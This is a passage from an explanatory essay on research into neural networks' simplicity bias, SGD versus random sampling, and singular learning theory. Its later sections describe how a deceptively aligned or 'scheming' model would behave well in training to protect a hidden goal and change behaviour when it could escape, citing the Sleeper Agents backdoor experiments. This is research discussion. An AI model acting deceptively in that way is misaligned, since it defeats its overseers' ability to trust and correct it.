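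Shah found the sampling result persuasive, but argued that SGD and random sampling cannot be identical, because networks trained with SGD sometimes show double descent and random sampling would not produce it. In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. Shah also thought that describing networks as "Bayesian" gave the wrong impression. Skalse agreed that it could be mildly misleading, since the result holds only for some distributions of starting weights. For example, SGD behaves nothing like a random sampler if every weight starts at zero.

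### Which kind of simplicity?

Shah was much less convinced by the group's use of the upper bound on P(f) to explain why the prior favours simple functions, because the argument from short codewords seemed to apply to any machine learning method, not just neural networks. Skalse answered that many methods do not meet the argument's conditions, which include a parameter-function map that is simple and already biased in some direction. But Skalse conceded that the argument leaves out the mechanism. It applies in the same way to networks built for images and for text, although their biases clearly differ.

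Another commenter objected to the group's use of functions on a finite list of inputs, such as strings of seven bits. Most practical inputs, such as photographs, have distances between them, and a sensible method gives similar answers for similar inputs. Such a method will look strongly biased towards simplicity when compared with picking a list of answers uniformly at random. In a perceptron, for instance, one large positive weight pushes the output towards 1 for every input in which the corresponding bit is 1, so the answers tend to clump. The commenter attributed this to treating inputs as points in space, not to anything special about neural networks.

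Skalse replied that finite functions are only a proxy, which the group needed to estimate probabilities by counting, and that most measures of complexity roughly agree. The commenter answered that they can disagree once distances are ignored. If a bell curve is cut into a trillion pieces and scattered along the number line, a measure that ignores distance rates the two distributions as equally simple, but someone who needs to send approximate values drawn from them will find the scattered one far harder to describe. This objection weakens the group's explanation of why the prior suits real data, but it does not affect the comparison between P_SGD and P_B, which involves no measure of complexity.

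Wentworth suggested that the bias is towards something like smoothness rather than low Kolmogorov complexity. Skalse agreed that many functions with short programs take up little room in parameter space, and gave the example of the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. A one-line program can compute it, but a standard fully connected network has trouble learning it for numbers written in binary. A network trained only on odd numbers won't reliably copy even ones, because the last digit is always 1 in its training data and the network has no simple way to represent the rule that each output digit equals the matching input digit. Such a network has trouble recognising palindromes for the same reason.

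In the discussion of *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a 2021 explainer, Wentworth again objected to using Kolmogorov complexity. Mingard agreed "100%" that it was not the best measure, and said the group referred to it only because of the bound, which worked well for several practical measures. By 2021, both Mingard and Skalse had accepted that the prior favours functions that are simple for a network, which is a narrower property than having a short program. This matters for the 2019 argument that a search procedure is a compact way to solve many mazes, because a network may not be able to represent a short search program easily.

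### Later tests of SGD against random sampling

The most direct test of the sampling claim is to draw random weights for a real network until it fits the data, without using a Gaussian process. Chiang and colleagues did this in 2023 and called the method "guess and check". *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) reports that Chiang and colleagues found that networks obtained by guessing generalise much like those trained with SGD, and concluded that the architecture is mainly responsible for generalisation.

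Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and found a flaw in it. With each method, they collected 2,000 small networks that correctly classified 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD classified 83.6% of new images correctly and guessing 82.8%. But those weights were so large that SGD nearly stopped learning once it had fitted the training images. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guessing barely changed. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training images, further training improved them in almost every case.

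Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of the networks. Wider networks did better when trained with SGD but not when found by guessing, so they attributed the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made networks found by guessing do worse, and it either hurt networks trained with SGD or made no difference to them. They attributed this effect of depth to the architecture.

These results conflict with the strongest reading of the 2021 paper. Peleg and Hein also object that its approximation assumes infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. But the two groups used very different amounts of data, and Mingard and colleagues had found that the match improves with more of it. The match may be poor with 16 images and good with 10,000. Guessing random networks until one fits the training data cannot settle this, because each extra example makes a fit rarer. A function chosen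 at random fits 16 two-way labels once in 65,536 attempts and 32 labels once in about four billion. Random networks have somewhat different odds, but the number of guesses needed also grows exponentially.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, found a way to study larger networks. They measured how far they could move a trained network's weights in many directions before its behaviour changed noticeably, and used this to estimate the volume of the surrounding region. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, they estimated the chance of landing in that region with random weights at 1 in 10<sup>360,000,000</sup>, or roughly twelve zeros per weight. The sampling claim depends on how the volumes of different solutions compare, so this small probability does not count against it.

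Scherlis and Belrose compared two versions of an image network with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally and trained the other to also do badly on a separate set of images, so that it fitted the training data but generalised poorly. By the end of training, the version that generalised poorly occupied a smaller volume, as the group's account predicts. This supports a link between volume and generalisation, but does not test whether SGD finds solutions with probability proportional to their volume.

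Scherlis and Belrose think it is "likely false" that training real networks amounts to exact Bayesian sampling. Gradient descent moves much faster in directions where the error changes steeply than in directions where it is almost flat, so the final weights are not spread over a low-error region as random draws would be. They find a weaker claim more plausible, that training reaches each separate region roughly in proportion to its volume but does not sample evenly within it. If they are right, Wentworth's model of training as a random draw of weights is wrong in detail, but it could still predict roughly which functions training finds.

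Theorists are still studying whether networks need gradient descent to generalise, for example in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) and *Deep lifts* (2026). In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) address the sampling claim using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning based on the geometry of low-error weights. They model the late stages of SGD as a fluid spreading through porous rock. They find that, under reasonable training settings, SGD settles locally into a version of the Bayesian distribution modified to account for how easily SGD can reach each region. The abstract of the conference version limits this result to plain SGD and to cases where training settles into a stable distribution. On this account, a solution could occupy much of parameter space and still be rare in practice if SGD has trouble reaching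 it.

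## 2022 to 2026: the group's results in arguments about deceptive alignment and singular learning theory

From 2022 on, alignment researchers used the group's results to argue for opposite conclusions about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because this serves a different goal. Evan Hubinger argued in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, that training will probably produce deceptive models by default.

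A deceptive model and an honest one can behave identically throughout training, so the training data do not favour either. Hubinger concluded that the outcome must depend on inductive bias. Because researchers understand that bias poorly, he considered two scenarios. Under high path dependence, separate training runs can produce very different models, depending on what each learns along the way. Under low path dependence, similar runs reach much the same simple solution.

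Hubinger saw evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of the language model BERT sometimes generalised very differently after further training on the same data, which suggested high path dependence. Grokking pointed the other way, since a network learning arithmetic does badly on new problems for a long time and then settles on the exact method. Hubinger also took the group's finding that SGD and random sampling produce functions with similar probabilities as a sign that the path training takes matters little. Overall, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

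The sampling experiments support a somewhat weaker claim, that researchers can predict the odds of each outcome without following the path of training. The experiments combined the results of many thousands of training runs, which did not all end at the same function. If one run in a hundred led to a deceptive model, their main result could still hold.

### From simplicity to deception

Hubinger assumed that training will eventually be so demanding that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. Three kinds of model would then do equally well:

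- An internally aligned model has the developers' goal built in.
- A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what the developers want and do it.
- A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal, and does what the developers want so that training will leave that goal alone.

In the low path dependence case, Hubinger described each model as a description of the world, a search procedure and an objective. Internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptive models need roughly the same description and procedure, so they differ mainly in the length of the objective. An internally aligned model's objective has to include everything the developers want. A corrigibly aligned model's objective has to identify whose wishes count, in a way that never fails. A deceptive model's objective can be any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins. As the developers' goal becomes more complicated,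 the deceptive objective stays just as short, so a bias towards simplicity should eventually favour the deceptive model.

Deceptive models have one disadvantage because they need extra computation to work out that playing along will serve their goal. Hubinger doubted that developers could rely on this. In experiments on double descent, the smallest network that could fit the training data had about the worst error on new data. Hubinger inferred that a strong bias towards fast computation would make models less useful.

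The group's results bear on only part of this argument.

| Step in the argument | Support from the group's results |
| --- | --- |
| The path of training matters little | Direct evidence, from fairly small networks and tasks with two possible answers |
| Training favours simple solutions | Good evidence for simple functions |
| Training favours algorithms with short code | Little, because P(f) does not separate algorithms that compute the same function |
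| A deceptive objective is shorter than an honest one | None |
| A bias towards speed would not prevent deception | None |

As with the two maze agents, a prior over functions could in principle favour either a deceptive model or an honest one over the other, because the two would behave differently once the deceptive model had a chance to pursue its own goal. But nobody has calculated such a prior for anything like an AI agent with goals.

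Hubinger also thought deception was likely under high path dependence. He argued that turning a half-trained model's crude goals into long-term ones would improve its performance faster than correcting them would. That argument does not use the group's results, so his conclusion does not depend on them.

### How much simplicity would deception save?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, used the same research more cautiously in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*. "Schemers" are roughly what Hubinger calls deceptively aligned models. Carlsmith cited Mingard's work as possible evidence that SGD selects simple functions, but added, "I haven't investigated this in any depth". He was more persuaded by a different argument for expecting simplicity, that a simpler algorithm leaves a model more parameters for earning reward.

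On that view, the advantage of a simpler goal looks tiny. Carlsmith supposed that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts like honesty, and that it has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A schemer saves less than that, because it still has to represent honesty to fake it. It can save only on the "pointer" that marks one of its concepts as its goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, a pointer needs at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

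If the group's exponential bias applied to those 50 bits, so that each extra bit halved a solution's prior probability, schemers would be about 10^15 times more likely. The saving is therefore trivial if simplicity matters only because it frees up parameters, but overwhelming if training favours simplicity for its own sake. Carlsmith drew the same distinction, between "contributors to reward" and "extra criteria", and thought it might not matter in the end.

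Training might overcome even a large disadvantage in the prior. Carlsmith supposed that schemers outnumber other models by 2^100 to one. If each step of gradient descent can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 extra steps could overcome those odds, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. Training would still need some reason to prefer the honest model, such as the time schemers waste on extra reasoning. Hubinger also thought the size of the gap was crucial, since developers might close a gap of 10 bits with fairly simple methods, but one of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. The group's experiments do not estimate that gap.

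Carlsmith pointed out that the simplicity argument has an odd implication: if SGD selected very strongly for simple goals, it might produce a schemer that wanted to maximise hydrogen, even if training had focused on gold coins. Carlsmith was sceptical of this, but was persuaded by a vaguer argument that many different goals could lead a model to scheme, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training will avoid it.

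### Simplicity as good news

Nora Belrose drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of bias, writing in a 2023 online discussion, "If anything the simplicity prior seems like good news for alignment." Simple functions, in this sense, are roughly those whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. In another comment, Belrose attributed generalisation to symmetries in the parameter-function map, which is close to the explanation Louis's group gives. Belrose later studied the volume of network solutions with Adam Scherlis.

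Belrose and Quintin Pope developed the case in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They compared the argument that schemers are numerous with an argument that neural networks should always overfit. One of their examples is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. Almost all of them get the other problems wrong, yet the network generalised. Belrose and Pope concluded that counting possible outcomes is a poor way to predict what SGD will find.

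The 2018 comparison between a network and an unbiased learner supports Belrose and Pope's objection to counting functions, but does not show whether deceptive models occupy more of parameter space than honest ones.

Belrose and Pope argued that future AI systems are unlikely to start scheming spontaneously, and put the probability at perhaps 0.1% or less. They argued that a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues show that it could escape, while networks tend to learn functions that change gradually. They also thought that scheming would require long chains of reasoning, which are hard to implement in networks because they behave like collections of shallower networks.

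Hubinger replied that the essay should have counted programs, including all the ways of filling in the parts of a program that do not matter. If a computer reads random bits from an endless tape, a program that needs n particular bits has probability 2^−n, whatever bits come after them. Memorising the data takes a lot of particular bits, so this kind of count favours learning the pattern.

The same count can favour deception even if each deceptive goal takes longer to describe than the honest one. Suppose the honest goal takes 20 bits to describe. A deceptive goal takes 25 bits, 15 to make it long-term and 10 to specify which goal it is, and any choice of those 10 bits works. There are then 2^10 deceptive goals, each with probability 2^−25, so their total probability is 2^−15, which is 32 times the honest goal's 2^−20. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on the assumption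 that making a goal long-term takes fewer bits than specifying the honest one.

Hubinger went further and called the absence of overfitting "the entire reason why deceptive alignment is likely", arguing that deception is a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of data. Belrose saw no reason why arguments about computer programs should apply to neural networks. Hubinger accepted that real networks are not biased purely towards short programs, but thought a pure bias of this kind was a reasonable first approximation.

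Hubinger also pointed to the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which researchers trained language models to misbehave in response to a trigger. Later safety training removed the behaviour from small models but not from large ones. Hubinger first wrote that this disproved the idea that training would naturally remove deceptive reasoning. After another researcher objected that the models had not become deceptive on their own, Hubinger called the results evidence, but not definitive.

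Carlsmith, who also replied to the essay, thought it would be more useful to examine the evidence on SGD's biases directly. Even if a preference for simple functions explains why networks do not overfit, researchers still have to find out whether schemers are simple in the relevant sense. Hubinger took simplicity to mean a short program, and Belrose took it to mean a function that does not change abruptly. Louis's group found a bias towards simplicity under several measures of complexity, but on small problems where those measures mostly agree. The measures may disagree about a schemer, which could have a short description and still change its behaviour abruptly.

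### Skalse and Murfet on singular learning theory

Skalse also defended the group's explanation of generalisation in a dispute over singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. In the AXRP podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, also a mathematician, explains that one can always change a neural network's weights in some directions without changing the network's behaviour. Models with this property are called singular, and many standard theorems of statistics do not apply to them.

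The theory measures complexity with a number λ, the learning coefficient. Roughly speaking, λ is half the number of parameters that matter near a given solution. More precisely, let V(t) be the volume of nearby weights whose error is within t of the minimum. For small t,

V(t) ≈ c t^λ

up to a logarithmic factor. Suppose a model has two weights, and its error is the sum of their squares. The weights with error below t form a disc with an area proportional to t, so λ = 1. If the error depends on only one of the weights, they form a strip with a width proportional to √t, so λ = 1/2. When t becomes 100 times smaller, the disc shrinks to a hundredth of its area, but the strip shrinks only to a tenth. With enough data, a Bayesian learner favours solutions with low error and, among equally accurate ones, those with low λ.

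In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Skalse argued that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks generalise, as some alignment researchers had hoped it would. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias depends on the distribution it draws its parameters from and on how those parameters map to functions. The theory's main theorems hold for a very wide range of both, so they cannot show that solutions with a low learning coefficient (λ) are simple functions.

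Skalse illustrated this with a learner that has 15 parameters and fits polynomials of the form

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The only training example is the point (1, 1). The constant function f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ both fit it, and most people would consider the constant function simpler. Skalse claimed that x⁴ has the lower λ because one can change its parameters in more directions without changing the function. He concluded that this learner would prefer complicated functions.

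The example does not seem to work. Each function fixes five coefficients, which typically leaves ten of the 15 directions free in both cases. Murfet was unsure which function had the lower λ, but he granted that one could build a learner in which the more complicated function did, which was all Skalse needed for the general point. Murfet explained that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct solution within a particular model, while Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the function itself.

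Murfet then separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, which Murfet thought singular learning theory came close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. Murfet agreed that the theory does not answer this, because an answer would have to draw on facts about neural networks. Skalse replied that this was "basically exactly" the criticism.

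They also agreed that introductory posts about the theory could mislead readers on this point, and that it might still help to explain sudden changes during training. Murfet still thought the theory had made progress on the second question. One of its formulas for the expected error on new data, after n examples, is

G(n) = L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution and ν is another quantity from the theory, the singular fluctuation. The question then becomes why all three are low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepted that this was relevant, but thought that studying the parameter-function map would bring researchers closer to an answer.

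Skalse presented the group's two main findings, the bias in the prior and the similarity between SGD and random sampling, as "the actual explanation" of generalisation. Skalse also used the sampling result to defend singular learning theory against the common complaint that real networks do not learn by Bayesian updating. Murfet thought the gap between real training and Bayesian updating was probably larger than Skalse did. Another commenter objected to the upper bound on P(f), much as Shah had, because it also holds for polynomial fits, which often generalise badly.

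Skalse valued this research partly as a way to predict how different architectures would generalise, including how likely each was to learn goal-directed behaviour. But Skalse had not actively worked on it for some years, and had prioritised reward learning and outer alignment.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) uses singular learning theory to warn that many sets of training data could lead to simplistic and dangerous solutions. The theory predicts that a learner will sometimes prefer a simpler, less accurate model to a more accurate but more complex one, and human values are complicated. It is less clear whether recent alignment papers build directly on the results of Louis's group.

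### Changing the bias

All these arguments assume that networks favour simple functions. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Mingard and colleagues tested what happens when this bias changes. They reused the seven-input functions from the 2018 experiments. According to a referee's summary in the *Peer Review File*, the networks had 10 layers of width 40. To change the prior without changing the task, the group spread the random weights widely enough to make the networks chaotic, meaning that each layer magnifies small differences between inputs.

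The altered networks still had a strong bias towards simple functions. But as Louis explains in the University of Oxford commentary, even slight departures from the usual bias made the networks much worse at learning simple functions. This is because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If the probability of each function falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and simple functions as a group can compete with the far more numerous complex ones.

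If the probability fell only as 2^−0.9K, a function with a complexity of 20 bits would still be 2^90 times more likely than one with a complexity of 120 bits. But there are about 2^100 times as many functions at the higher complexity, so together they would be about 1,000 times more likely than all the 20-bit functions. A network could therefore be much more likely to produce any given simple function than any given complex one, and still usually produce a complex one.

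This is good evidence that the prior affects generalisation, at least on small problems, and the group found a similar effect on other learning tasks. It also means that people whose arguments about deception refer only to "a simplicity bias" need to say how strong the bias is and what kind of simplicity it favours.

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney and colleagues examined networks with random weights and found that the bias towards simple functions depends on components such as ReLU activations, residual connections and layer normalisation. With other components, they could build networks that favour more complex functions. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney and colleagues used an automated method to find activation functions suited to particular tasks. On images, the best ones were very similar to those in common use. On some other tasks, including those with tabular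 data and those in which networks tend to learn misleading shortcuts, activation functions that favoured more complex functions did better. Developers may therefore have some control over the bias, although nobody has shown that changing it would make deception less likely.

Louis does not appear to have taken a public position on AI alignment. The outline of Louis's 2025 talk on inductive bias covers simplicity, Zipf's law and how networks learn features, but not safety. Louis's most relevant remark in the University of Oxford commentary is that people find it hard to explain or challenge AI systems' decisions because they do not understand how neural networks reach them.
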